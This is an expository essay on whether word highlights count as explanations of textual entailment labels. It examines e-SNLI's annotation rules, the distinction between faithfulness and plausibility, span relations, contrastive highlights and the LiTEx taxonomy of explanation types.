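# Word highlights as explanations of textual entailment: what they capture and what they leave out

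## Textual entailment, highlights and the forms an explanation can take

A text, called the premise, entails another, called the hypothesis, if a reader who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. Since the mid-2000s, computer scientists have tested how well programs draw inferences from ordinary language by having them recognise this relation, known as textual entailment. A program can reach the right answer for a bad reason, so some datasets now supply an explanation with each answer. The simplest kind is a highlight, in which an annotator marks the words in the two texts that decide the answer. Whether highlights explain enough to count as explanations depends on what the explanation is for and on what other kinds of explanation contain.

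### The task and its labels

In one pair from e-SNLI, a large dataset of explained labels, the premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck". This pair is labelled entailment. The other two labels are contradiction and neutral. Contradiction means that the hypothesis cannot be true if the premise is. With the same premise, an invented hypothesis such as "The man is asleep in bed" would get that label. Neutral covers the remaining cases. For example, "The man is repairing his own truck" is consistent with the premise, but the premise doesn't establish whether he is repairing anything or who owns the truck.

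The order of the two texts matters. If they were swapped, the label would become neutral, because the man touching a truck may or may not be wearing an orange vest.

The task of assigning the label is now called natural language inference (NLI). It was first called recognising textual entailment, and Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, traces the change mainly to influential work by Bill MacCartney in 2009 and by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2015. The earliest datasets had only two labels, yes and no. A handout for Stanford CS224U (2020), a university course on language understanding, shows with pairs of single words what the third label adds. "Crow" entails "bird" under either scheme. "Bird" does not entail "crow", and "turtle" does not entail "linguist", so with two labels both of these pairs get "no". With three labels, the first pair is neutral because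 a bird might be a crow, and the second is a contradiction because nothing is both a turtle and a linguist.

Much of the work on highlights uses the SNLI corpus. The Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* describes it as 570,000 English sentence pairs that people wrote and labelled by hand, balanced across the three labels. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, in *e-SNLI* (2018), added explanations to these pairs. Annotators saw each pair with its label, highlighted the words they considered essential to that label, and then wrote a reason in their own words.

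The labels in SNLI record ordinary judgement, which is looser than logical proof. Strictly speaking, a man can lean over a truck without touching it. The Stanford NLP Group gives judgements from five people for each of its sample pairs, and the five do not always agree. For the premise "An older and younger man smiling" and a hypothesis about two men laughing at cats on the floor, four people chose neutral and one chose entailment. Nearly all SNLI premises are photo captions, and by convention the two sentences are taken to describe the same scene. All five judges therefore found a contradiction between a race car starting up in front of a crowd and a man driving down a lonely road, although both could happen on the same afternoon in different places.

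### Three forms of explanation

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations and sorts them into highlights, free-text explanations and structured explanations. In all of them, the explanations address why an input has a particular label. Researchers collect these explanations to give models extra training material, to train models to explain their own predictions, and to compare models' explanations with human ones.

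A highlight is a subset of the input. For the truck pair, it might consist of "leans over" from the premise and "touching" from the hypothesis. Some papers call such a subset an extractive rationale or, in fact-checking, evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer "highlight" because "rationale" suggests a human-like intention behind a machine's output. In the Hugging Face copy of e-SNLI, each highlight is stored as only two lists of word positions, one per sentence. In one entailment pair, the premise describes several men in hard hats operating a giant pulley system, and the hypothesis is that they are wearing protective gear. The highlighted words are "Several men", "operating" and "giant pulley system" in the premise and "wearing protective gear" in the hypothesis. No field in the record pairs words from one list with words from the other.

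A free-text explanation is a reason written in ordinary sentences, and its author may use words that occur in neither text. The e-SNLI annotator who explained the truck pair added the word "implies": "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." Annotators sometimes add background knowledge too. In an example given by Wiegreffe and Marasović, a race dog runs on the track in the premise and around his yard in the hypothesis. The explanation of the contradiction is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, a fact that appears in neither sentence.

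Structured explanations fall between these two. People write them in natural language but in a fixed format, which may be a chain of facts leading to an answer in one dataset and a set of permitted inference rules in another. For NLI, the most compact version is a span relation, which consists of a premise span (a run of consecutive words), a hypothesis span and the name of the semantic relation between them. For the truck pair, one relation would be that "leans over" entails "touching". A fuller explanation would add that "a man in an orange vest" entails "a man" and that "a pickup truck" entails "a truck", and the three relations together would cover every content word of the hypothesis. A proof tree is more elaborate. Abzianidze proposes proofs that break the two sentences into smaller and smaller parts, with a named rule for each step.

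Other work draws these boundaries differently. *LiTEx* (2025), a taxonomy of the explanations people give for NLI labels, counts highlights among the "structured formats", presumably because a list of marked words is easier to process than a paragraph. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses a broader definition of "highlight explanation" that also covers pairs of connected spans. The narrower usage is more convenient here because the question is what a connection between spans adds. A highlight here means a set of marked words with no connections between them, and a list of span relations counts as a structured explanation.

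### Why the label is right, and why a model chose it

Two kinds of word highlights look the same on the page. A person can mark the words that make the label correct, which requires no model. A program can mark the words that led a model to its prediction. Since wrong predictions also have causes, the program can do this even when the model's label is incorrect.

In the usual set-up for highlights of the second sort, as Sun describes it, a method assigns every word or word fragment $x_i$ of the input a score $a_i$, which estimates how much $x_i$ contributed to the model's prediction. The top-scoring words become the highlight. The most direct way to get the scores is to delete or mask one word at a time and measure how the prediction changes. For example, if a model gives the truck pair a 90 per cent probability of entailment, and 50 per cent without "touching", then "touching" scores 0.4.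 Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word's numerical representation. Some fit a simple, readable model that imitates the large one on inputs close to a given one, and others average a word's contribution over many combinations of the remaining words.

A single score per word cannot show that two words mattered together, so some methods score pairs. Sun writes the result for spans as a set of triples $(s_p, s_q, w_{pq})$, where $s_p$ and $s_q$ are spans from different parts of the input and $w_{pq}$ is the estimated importance of their interaction. These triples resemble a list of span relations, but the third element is a number and does not identify the relation. A high weight on the pair "leans over" and "touching" is equally compatible with the model treating one as implying the other and with the model treating them as opposites.

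An explanation that answers the question about the label should be correct, which Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, defines as correctly arguing for the true label. Camburu warns against confusing this with faithfulness, the standard for the question about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

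A highlight can easily be faithful without being convincing, and vice versa. A crude classifier might answer "entailment" whenever the same noun appears in both sentences. It would label the truck pair correctly, and a faithful highlight of its prediction would mark "truck" twice, which a reader would find a poor reason. The same reader would find "leans over" and "touching" a good reason, but highlighting those words would misrepresent how this classifier made its prediction.

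Useful highlights can also be inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, since they would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation. Yet every highlight would misrepresent which words the model had relied on.

Plausibility is also different from correctness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it convinces people of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. A convincing explanation of a wrong label is therefore plausible but incorrect, and it may or may not be faithful.

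Human highlights are used to evaluate the plausibility of a model's explanations, commonly by measuring the overlap between the words a method marks and the words annotators marked. Wiegreffe and Marasović treat high overlap as a sign of plausibility, as does Sun. Overlap does not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out any use of human judgement to evaluate faithfulness, because people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness work on the model itself, for instance by deleting the marked words and checking whether its prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is always simpler than the computation it describes, so a close enough look will find some mismatch, and the practical question is whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

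### Names for the relations between spans

Labelling how spans relate requires a set of relations. The set in the table comes largely from *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023), which introduces SpanEx, a dataset in which annotators connect spans across the two texts and name each connection.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Two spans denote the same thing | "two young children" and "two kids" |
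| Hypernym | The more general of two spans | "a couple" is a hypernym of "two married people" |
| Antonym | Two spans exclude each other | "one tan girl" and "a boy" |
| Alignment | The pairing of a premise span with its counterpart in the hypothesis | "leans over" with "touching" |
| Unaligned span | A span with no counterpart in the other text | "the cats playing on the floor", where the premise has only two men smiling |

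"Antonym" has a broader meaning here than in a dictionary. "A tan girl" and "a boy" count as antonyms because the two descriptions cannot fit the same person, even though they are not opposites in the way that hot and cold are. The turtle and the linguist would also be antonyms by this standard.

Synonymy and antonymy are symmetric, so it does not matter which span is in the premise and which is in the hypothesis. The order does matter for hypernyms, because a hypernym is the more general expression. For example, "animal" is a hypernym of "dog", because every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog. In a plain affirmative sentence, entailment runs from the specific to the general, so a hypernym in the hypothesis fits the label entailment, and a hypernym in the premise fits neutral. Ray Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the first case with workers who join for a French dinner in the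 premise and for a dinner in the hypothesis. Swapping the two sentences gives the second case, because the premise then does not specify the kind of dinner.

SpanEx records entailment between spans as a hypernym relation, with a tag showing which side has the more general span. Saying that "leans over" entails "touching" is therefore the same claim as saying that "touching" is a hypernym of "leans over", though "hypernym" is a slightly odd term for a verb. Natural logic, which reasons over the words of a sentence without translating them into formulas, uses different names. It calls the relation between "couch" and "sofa" equivalence, and the relation between "crow" and "bird" forward entailment.

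The importance of unaligned spans, which Ray Choudhury and colleagues call danglers, also depends on whether they occur in the premise or the hypothesis. Extra detail in the premise usually doesn't prevent entailment. If an annotator aligns only "a man" with "a man" in the truck pair, "in an orange vest" has no counterpart, but the label is still entailment. Extra detail in the hypothesis adds a claim that the premise may not support, such as the cats on the floor, which are a good reason for the label neutral.

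## The argument that a highlight is only part of an explanation

Abzianidze accepts that highlighted words are part of the explanation of a label but denies that they are an explanation. Abzianidze's example comes from RTE-2, a 2006 competition in recognising textual entailment. The premise is that "drugs that slow down or halt Alzheimer's disease" work best when people take them early. The hypothesis is "Alzheimer's disease is treated using drugs", and the label is entailment. Abzianidze focuses on "slow down" and "halt" in the premise and "treated" in the hypothesis. Highlighting these words shows a reader where to look, but leaves out the fact that slowing down or halting a disease entails treating it. Abzianidze considers these relations a necessary part of the explanation.

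The demand comes from the view that a model making a sound inference should interpret the relevant parts of both texts, apply reasonable rules, and use knowledge of language or the world where needed. A highlight identifies the relevant parts but contains no rules or knowledge.

Camburu and colleagues took a similar view when they created e-SNLI. They thought a correct explanation must "articulate a link between the keywords", so their software checked that each written reason included some words that the annotator had not highlighted. Other researchers still use the highlights without the written reasons. For example, *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) treats the highlighted words in e-SNLI as the ones that a plausible explanation of a model's prediction should emphasise.

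### What a reader needs to know

The table lists what someone would need in order to understand the label of the Alzheimer's pair and compares it with a highlight of "slow down", "halt" and "treated".

| What the reader needs | Answer for this pair | In the highlight? |
|---|---|---|
| Which words matter | "slow down", "halt" and "treated" | Yes, though others may matter too |
| Which span corresponds to which | "slow down" and "halt" both correspond to "treated" | No |
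| What relation holds, and in which direction | Each premise span entails "treated", but "treated" entails neither | No |
| What background knowledge is involved | Giving a patient a drug that slows a disease counts as treatment, even without a cure | No |
| How the label follows | Whichever side of the "or" is true of a drug, using it is treatment | No |

Even the "yes" needs qualification, because the hypothesis is that people use drugs against the disease, which would be false if the drugs existed but no patient received them. The word "administer" in the premise suggests that patients do receive them, so an annotator could reasonably highlight it too.

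Annotators can also mark too much. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) compares highlights with the written reasons that accompany them. On average, the reasons mention 57 per cent of the highlighted words, and many highlights cover whole clauses when the reason discusses only a few words in them.

Matching the spans is easy here because the hypothesis has only one. If each text had three marked spans, there would be six ways to pair them one to one, and the highlight would not show which pairing was right.

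Background knowledge is harder to supply, because "halt" does not entail "treat" in general. A cold winter, for example, can halt an epidemic without treating anyone. The entailment holds in this pair because a drug is halting a disease. Writing down only that "halt" entails "treat" would also leave this out, and Abzianidze agrees that adding the span relations still leaves the explanation far from complete. Abzianidze proposes filling the last row of the table with a formal proof.

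### Pairs with the same marked words and different labels

"A dog runs" entails "An animal runs". Swapping the sentences changes the label to neutral, because the animal might be a horse. The deciding words are "dog" and "animal" in both cases, so the set of highlighted words doesn't determine the label on its own.

A highlight also records which sentence each word is in. Readers who see "dog" highlighted in the premise and "animal" in the hypothesis can work out the direction of the entailment, but only if they already know that every dog is an animal.

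Under the e-SNLI rules, the two pairs would have different words marked. Camburu and colleagues required annotators to mark at least one word in the premise for entailment and at least one in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, they allowed marks only in the hypothesis. In the reversed pair, then, an annotator could mark "dog" but not "animal". Anyone who knew these rules could identify every neutral pair by its unmarked premise, even in a language they couldn't read, so the marks would reveal the label without giving any reason for it.

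Another example from Camburu and colleagues shows that stating the relation may not be enough either. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Their point is about written reasons, but it applies equally to highlights and span relations. "Woman" and "person" are natural words to mark in both pairs, although a careful annotator would also mark "no" in the contradiction. The relation between "woman" and "person" and its direction are the same in both pairs, but the label follows from the relation in a different way.

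Camburu and colleagues think such ambiguity is uncommon in e-SNLI. They trained a classifier to guess the label from the written reason alone, and it was right for 96.83 per cent of the SNLI test set. Stock phrasing probably accounts for some of this accuracy. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, e-SNLI reasons largely follow 28 label-specific templates, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment, where X and Y are expressions from the sentence pair. A highlight could preserve both expressions but would lose the connecting phrase "is another form of", which points to the label.

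### What readers can supply for themselves

People normally read a highlight with both sentences in front of them, and an English speaker who sees "dog" and "animal" marked doesn't need to be told that dogs are animals. Saying so might even be bad practice. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on how people explain things to each other, including the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Miller infers that explainers should leave out causes that they think their listeners already know. For example, faulty seals are a better explanation of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than oxygen in the atmosphere. The explosion needed oxygen too, but everyone knows that oxygen is present at every launch. Similarly, the step from "dog" to "animal" depends on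 the fact that dogs are animals, but readers already know that.

Extra information can also get in the way. In experiments by Tetlock and Boettger that Miller describes, participants predicted a student's grades after learning that the student studied for 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made their predictions less extreme. A complete list of span relations for the truck pair would include the fact that "a man" entails "a man", and such items could distract from the connection between "leans over" and "touching".

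Readers can supply the relation the annotator had in mind only if they would have thought of it themselves. In the e-SNLI pair about the giant pulley system, most readers would connect the men's hard hats with the protective gear, but the annotator marked the pulley system and not the hats. Perhaps the annotator thought that people doing such work always wear protective gear, or perhaps they overlooked the hats. A reader can find a good reason for the label in the two sentences but cannot tell whether it was the annotator's reason. Some prompts in *LiTEx* reflect this uncertainty by giving a language model a label and a highlight and asking for all possible explanations.

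The reply is weaker still when a program uses the highlight. Suppose a researcher uses a program to score a model by how many of its highlighted words match the annotator's. If both marked "dog" and "animal", the model gets full marks even if it treats the two words as opposites, because the scoring program has no information about how the words are related.

### Selective and contrastive explanations

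Other kinds of explanation also leave things out, so incompleteness alone cannot disqualify highlights. Miller reports that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and usually pick one or two causes from a great many. The written reason for the truck pair, that leaning over a pickup truck implies touching it, omits the fact that a pickup truck is a truck. Formal proofs also have to leave some steps unexplained. One of Abzianidze's proofs assumes without proof that hovering is a kind of flying. Abzianidze also criticises entailment trees, in which sentences support further sentences until they reach a conclusion, because each step is itself an unexplained entailment. The same criticism applies to the statement that "halt" entails "treat".

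However, the research on how people select causes also gives a reason to be dissatisfied with highlights. Miller argues that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. What happened is called the fact, and the alternative the foil. A good explanation picks out a difference between them. Suppose Elizabeth opened a door because she was hot. This explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot was a reason to do either.

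In NLI, the foils are the two labels that the pair did not receive. To explain why "A dog runs" entails "An animal runs" rather than contradicting it, it is enough to say that something can be both a dog and an animal. Explaining why the pair is not neutral requires the stronger fact that every dog is an animal. A highlight marks the same two words, "dog" and "animal", in both cases. Those words also decide the label of the reversed pair, which is neutral. An explanation can reasonably be selective, but a highlight selects words when the question calls for a fact about them.

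Miller's review covers only causal explanations, whereas the word "halt" does not cause the Alzheimer's premise to entail its hypothesis. The comparison is still fairly close, because one of Miller's main examples is also about assigning labels. In it, a program classifies pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. Six legs are a good reason to call something a beetle instead of a spider, but not instead of a fly, because flies also have six legs.

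In a study by Kulesza and colleagues that Miller summarises, people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether the explanation was correct) and completeness (whether it identified all the underlying causes). Participants liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they received them. A good highlight is sound and incomplete in roughly this sense. However, the result is most relevant to pairs in which the connection is not obvious, because people can't easily guess how a recommendation system works but can easily guess how dogs are related to animals.

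### Highlights as summaries and as evidence

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg examine how people interpret highlights that models produce. They treat a highlight as an incomplete description of how a model reached its decision. For a text $x$ of $n$ words, a highlight is a sequence $h \in \{0,1\}^n$, where $h_i = 1$ if word $i$ is marked. The sequence does not specify how to interpret the marks. People interpret them through what psychologists call social attribution, which means ascribing intentions to whoever or whatever made the decision.

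Jacovi and Goldberg identify two main ways of reading a highlight, as a summary or as evidence. A summary consists of important words that were selected before the decision and contain enough information to make it. Evidence consists of words that support a decision already made from the full text.

Some models seem to produce summaries by design. One component, the selector $m_s$, chooses the words, and another, the predictor $m_p$, sees only the chosen words:

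$$m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) \odot x)$$

Here $\odot$ means that the model keeps the marked words and hides the others. Researchers commonly call these highlights faithful because the predictor sees nothing else. But the selector could learn to predict the label itself and encode it in which words it marks, for instance by marking the start of the text for one label and the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

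To see whether highlights could carry such codes, they trained a classifier to guess models' decisions from the positions of the marks alone. On film reviews with two possible labels, it guessed one model's decisions correctly 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The positions therefore contained information about the label, though this doesn't prove that the predictor was using them. Unmarked premises in e-SNLI also contain information about the label, but because of an annotation rule.

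A selector can also mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a long, mixed review of a book holder from which the selector passes only the word "nice" to the predictor, which answers "positive". The highlight is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the selector weighed the reviewer's complaints about the price and the clamps.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model first makes a prediction from the full text, then selects some words, and then checks that it would make the same prediction from those words alone. The resulting highlight is meant to be read only as evidence. The human highlights in e-SNLI are also better read this way, because the annotators knew the label before they marked any words. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that summaries are relevant to NLI at all. Someone who reads shortened versions of two texts still has to work out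 how the texts are related.

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), which builds on Jacovi and Goldberg's work, separates evidence from interpretation and holds that evidence has no inherent meaning until it is interpreted. The framework is about models, but the distinction fits the Alzheimer's pair well. "Halt" and "treated" are the evidence, and the interpretation is that using a drug to halt a disease is a way of treating it.

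Jacovi and Goldberg also propose a contrastive kind of highlight. Suppose that a model has assigned label $c$ and the user wants to know why it didn't assign another label, $\hat{c}$. The user marks some words $h$ that seem to support $\hat{c}$. If the model does predict $\hat{c}$ from those words alone, a program searches for the smallest larger highlight that brings back the original prediction:

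$$h_c = \operatorname*{argmin}_{h' \supset h,\; m_p(h' \odot x) = c} |h'|$$

The words in $h_c$ that were not in $h$ changed the model's decision. In an automatic version of the method, the program chooses $h$. In one example, a model misclassified a business story about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology. The model classified the story correctly without its headline, but adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" and "Users" restored the error.

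This procedure meets Miller's requirement better than an ordinary highlight because it finds words that separate the fact from the foil. It still does not explain why the model associates "Siemens" with technology more than with business. For NLI, a contrastive highlight might show that "animal" leads the model to choose entailment over neutral without identifying the relation between "animal" and "dog".

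### The meaning of "explanation" and the information lost

Wiegreffe and Marasović, who count highlights as explanations, say that no definition of "explanation" covers every case and recommend that researchers choose one to suit the task. They therefore differ from Abzianidze partly in how they use the word.

Wiegreffe and Marasović consider a highlight a valid explanation only if the marked words together give a reasonable indication of the label. This is easy to achieve with a film review. Marking "extraordinarily horrendous" shows why a review is negative, because those words count directly towards the label. It is harder in NLI, because the label describes how two texts are related, and a word in one of them rarely determines it.

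Neutral pairs are the hardest to explain with highlights. In one example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the hypothesis is that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The annotator highlighted "man" and "running on the sidewalk" in the hypothesis. The pair is neutral because the premise has no information about whether he is running, and an annotator can't highlight missing information. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that only the written reasons in e-SNLI truly justify its neutral labels. They therefore agree with Abzianidze that highlights do not explain the label for neutral pairs, which make up about a third of SNLI.

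Abzianidze does not reserve the word "explanation" for complete explanations either, and counts a set of word relations among the simplest structured explanations despite thinking that relations alone leave out a lot. The important difference between a relation and a highlight seems to be that a relation is a claim. A reader can dispute, and perhaps disprove, that slowing down a disease entails treating it. If "slow down" and "treated" are only highlighted, the reader can dispute only that these words matter, whether or not the highlight is called an explanation.

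How much information is lost depends on the sentence pair and on who is using the highlight. When only one relation makes sense, as with "dog" and "animal", a human reader loses almost nothing, and the objection is mostly about terminology. When several relations would fit, or when the connection depends on a debatable belief about the world, the reader cannot recover the annotator's reason by rereading the sentences. A program that receives only the highlights has no relation unless it has learned one elsewhere. Large language models often have, but Abzianidze points out that a model may have learned that "halt" entails "treat" before it saw the pair, so its ability to state the relation is not good evidence that it reasoned soundly to the label.

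## How the e-SNLI highlights were collected and what they record

Camburu and colleagues meant the written explanations in e-SNLI to show why each pair has its label, and the highlights were a step towards writing them. Workers first marked words to use in their explanation, and software then compared the explanation with the marked words. Some patterns in the highlights come from this procedure and would probably differ under another.

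### From label to marks to sentence

The workers were 6,325 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each explained 86 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 403, so the workload was very uneven. These figures imply that a randomly chosen explanation came from a worker who wrote, on average, nearly 2,000 explanations. The habits of a fairly small group therefore had a large influence on the dataset.

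In one contradiction pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", and in the hypothesis an adult is walking away "empty-handed". The worker saw the label and first marked words, for which "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed" would have been natural choices. The worker then wrote the explanation "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The explanation had to include at least half of the marked words, spelled as in the original. Requiring all of them could have forced workers to write ungrammatically. The explanation also had to include some unmarked words, and here "implies using hands" links the marked ones. Other checks rejected very short explanations and copies of the premise or hypothesis.

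The standard for a correct reason varied with the label, as the marking rules did.

| Label | Rule for marks | What a correct written reason had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that is not in the premise |
| Contradiction | At least one word in each text | At least one conflicting element |
| Neutral | Words in the hypothesis only | At least one unsupported element |

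Camburu and colleagues barred workers from marking words in the premise of neutral pairs, to emphasise that the order of the texts matters and to stop workers from confusing the premise with the hypothesis. They also used the marking rules to filter out incorrect explanations. Both purposes concern the quality of the explanations workers wrote.

### Patterns that come from the rules

The instructions encouraged workers to focus on the less obvious elements and to ignore anything that the hypothesis repeats word for word. An unmarked word in e-SNLI may therefore be essential to the label but too obvious to mention. In the truck pair, a worker would have had little reason to mark "man", which occurs in both sentences. But if the hypothesis were about a woman touching a truck, the premise would no longer support it.

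The ban on premise marks removed more information. In one neutral pair, a dark-haired woman stands behind a laughing child in a swing, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The worker explained, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." This describes two relations, each between a premise word and a hypothesis word. The worker could mark "daughter" and "mother" but not "child" or "woman", so the highlight is missing half of each relation, although the worker had clearly noticed it.

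The same pair shows why two good highlights can have no words in common. The premise doesn't establish that the woman is young or that she is playing. A worker who marked only "young" and wrote about her age would also have met the standard, because one unsupported element was enough. If a researcher scored a model against the marks "mother" and "daughter", the model would lose points for choosing "young", even though it is just as good a reason for the label.

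For entailment pairs, workers could leave the hypothesis unmarked. In the truck pair, marking only "leans over" would have satisfied the rule, but readers would have had no marked words in the hypothesis to connect it with.

The software also required each reason to use at least half of the marked words, so the overlap between highlights and reasons is weak evidence that the marked words express what the worker was thinking. A reason could still depend on any number of unmarked words in the two sentences.

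### Errors in the written reasons

To estimate the dataset's quality, Camburu and colleagues graded the written reasons for 1,000 randomly chosen pairs. A reason that gave only $k$ of the $n$ arguments it needed scored $k/n$, and one that merely repeated details of the two sentences counted as incorrect. The error rate was 9.62 per cent overall, with 19.55 per cent for entailment, 9.38 per cent for contradiction and 7.26 per cent for neutral.

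Explanations of entailment were worse partly because they had to meet a higher standard. Workers had to justify every new part of the hypothesis, but they had an incentive to write little and often gave just one argument. Many entailed hypotheses were also almost a subset of the premise, which tempted workers to repeat them instead of explaining. Formulaic answers were a wider problem, so Camburu and colleagues searched the whole dataset for explanations close to templates such as "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]", and collected new ones for the 11 per cent that matched.

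None of these figures measures the quality of the highlights. A worker could sensibly highlight "leans over" and "touching" and then write an uninformative sentence, or highlight several irrelevant words and still write a good sentence, as long as it repeated half of the highlighted words.

A further test has the same limitation. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to write reasons and another to predict labels, and showed both only the hypothesis. On the first 100 test pairs, the label model got 66 right, but the reason model scored the equivalent of only about 7 correct reasons. A good reason is therefore much harder to guess without the premise than a label is. The same may not be true of a highlight, especially in neutral pairs, where every mark is in the hypothesis. Words such as "friends" and "old" are common in neutral hypotheses, and a program might learn to mark them without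 seeing the premise.

### Eight types of reason

Camburu and colleagues collected three explanations for each pair in the validation and test sets, so readers can compare explanations for the same label. *LiTEx* compares them for 1,002 randomly selected pairs. The researchers first split long explanations that seemed to contain several inferences, which raised the total from 3,006 to 3,108. One trained annotator then assigned each explanation to one of eight types.

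| Type | What the reason relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Two expressions refer to the same person or thing | The person biking in the hypothesis is the man in the premise |
| Syntactic | The hypothesis rearranges or rephrases the premise | "The women were walking downtown" restates a longer description |
| Semantic | Word meanings, such as synonymy or category membership | A red plaid hat is a type of hat |
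| Pragmatic | Meaning that the text implies | A girl who has taken off her shoes is barefoot |
| Absence of mention | The premise lacks some information | The premise doesn't mention a lake |
| Logical structure conflict | Two claims exclude each other | Three is not two |
| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts | Not all houses have swimming pools |
| Inferential knowledge | Customs, norms and typical causes | A girl in a blue dress need not be a flower girl at a wedding |

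Semantic reasons are the closest match for span relations, since both concern the same connections between words. Absence of mention corresponds to an unaligned span in the hypothesis. Inferential knowledge is the most common type, at about 31 per cent. A span relation could record the conclusion of such a reason, but not the custom or expectation behind it.

Two annotators sorted a separate set of 201 explanations from 67 pairs to test whether people could apply the types consistently. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.862, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This agreement is high, but it is only indirect evidence about the main set, which one person sorted.

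In 613 of the 1,002 pairs (61.2 per cent), the explanations belonged to more than one type. Splitting long reasons created only 102 extra explanations, so at least 511 pairs had more than one type without any splitting. The proportion was 78 per cent for entailment, 57 per cent for contradiction and 48 per cent for neutral. The e-SNLI instructions may have contributed to this difference, because only entailment reasons had to cover every new part of the hypothesis.

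Explanation types don't always match differences in reasoning. In one entailment pair, a person works at a steel apparatus with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. One worker wrote that being "with" the pile implies being near it, which the annotator classified as semantic. Another wrote that if the person is with the pile on the ground, they are near it, which is practically the same reason but counted as inferential knowledge. A third wrote that someone near the coconuts would be standing outside, a different and rather confused reason that also counted as inferential knowledge. The 61.2 per cent figure therefore shows that varied explanations are common in e-SNLI, but it isn't an exact count of pairs with different reasons.

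### One highlight with two reasons

Workers can highlight the same words for different reasons. In an example from *LiTEx*, the premise is "A man in an Alaska sweatshirt stands behind a counter", the hypothesis is "The man is wearing a tank top", and the label is contradiction. Two workers both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". *On Human Label Variation and Explanations in Natural Language Inference* (Peng, 2025) gives their reasons in full. One worker wrote that the man cannot wear a sweatshirt and a tank top at the same time. The other wrote that a man in Alaska would typically not wear a tank top because it is cold there for most of the year.

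The second reason is much weaker. A man can wear an Alaska sweatshirt anywhere, and this man is behind a counter, probably indoors. Someone who saw only the highlight would assume the first reason and have no cause to suspect the second.

The second reason also depends on "Alaska", which neither worker marked. The reason passed the half-reuse check because it repeats "tank" and "top", two of the three marked words. If the worker who wrote it had marked "Alaska", the two highlights would have been different. This example is therefore better evidence of how people highlighted under the e-SNLI rules than of what highlights can express in principle.

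Highlights are harder to improve for one pair in the *LiTEx* conference slides. The premise describes a choir singing in a church, the hypothesis is that the church has cracks in the ceiling, and the label is neutral. One explanation is that nothing indicates any cracks, and another is that not all churches have them. "Cracks in the ceiling" is the natural phrase to highlight for both, and no better choice of words would show which reason the annotator had in mind. The reasons are also complementary, because for the label to be neutral, the premise must not mention the ceiling and general knowledge about churches must not settle whether it has cracks.

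Different highlights also sometimes accompany essentially the same explanation. In the truck pair, one person might mark "leans over" and "touching", and another "leans over a pickup truck" and "touching a truck". Both could write that leaning over a truck implies touching it, so differences between highlights may reflect only how many words people tend to mark.

### Highlight length and the neutral rule

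*LiTEx* also compares the number of marked words across the eight types of explanation. Syntactic explanations have the longest highlights in both sentences, while explanations that rely on factual or inferential knowledge have short ones. For absence of mention, annotators marked very few words in the premise and more in the hypothesis. *LiTEx* interprets these patterns as evidence that highlights differ with the type of reasoning, and it takes the marks for absence of mention to identify the new information in the hypothesis.

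That interpretation is plausible, but the rule against premise marks would produce a similar pattern by itself. Absence of mention occurs mainly in neutral pairs, where workers could not mark the premise whatever their reason was. Let $q$ be the share of a type's explanations that come from neutral pairs, and let $m$ be the average number of premise words that workers mark in the other pairs. The average over all pairs is then

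$$(1-q)\,m$$

Suppose workers always mark four premise words when the rules allow it. A type that is 90 per cent neutral would then average 0.4 marked premise words, and one that is 10 per cent neutral would average 3.6, solely because their labels are distributed differently.

The averages in *LiTEx* combine the labels. A fair test would compare the types within a single label, for instance by checking whether absence of mention still has few premise marks in contradiction pairs. Combining the labels also affects the other premise figures to some extent, because syntactic explanations are mostly for entailment, where workers had to mark the premise, while the two knowledge types are spread more evenly across the labels.

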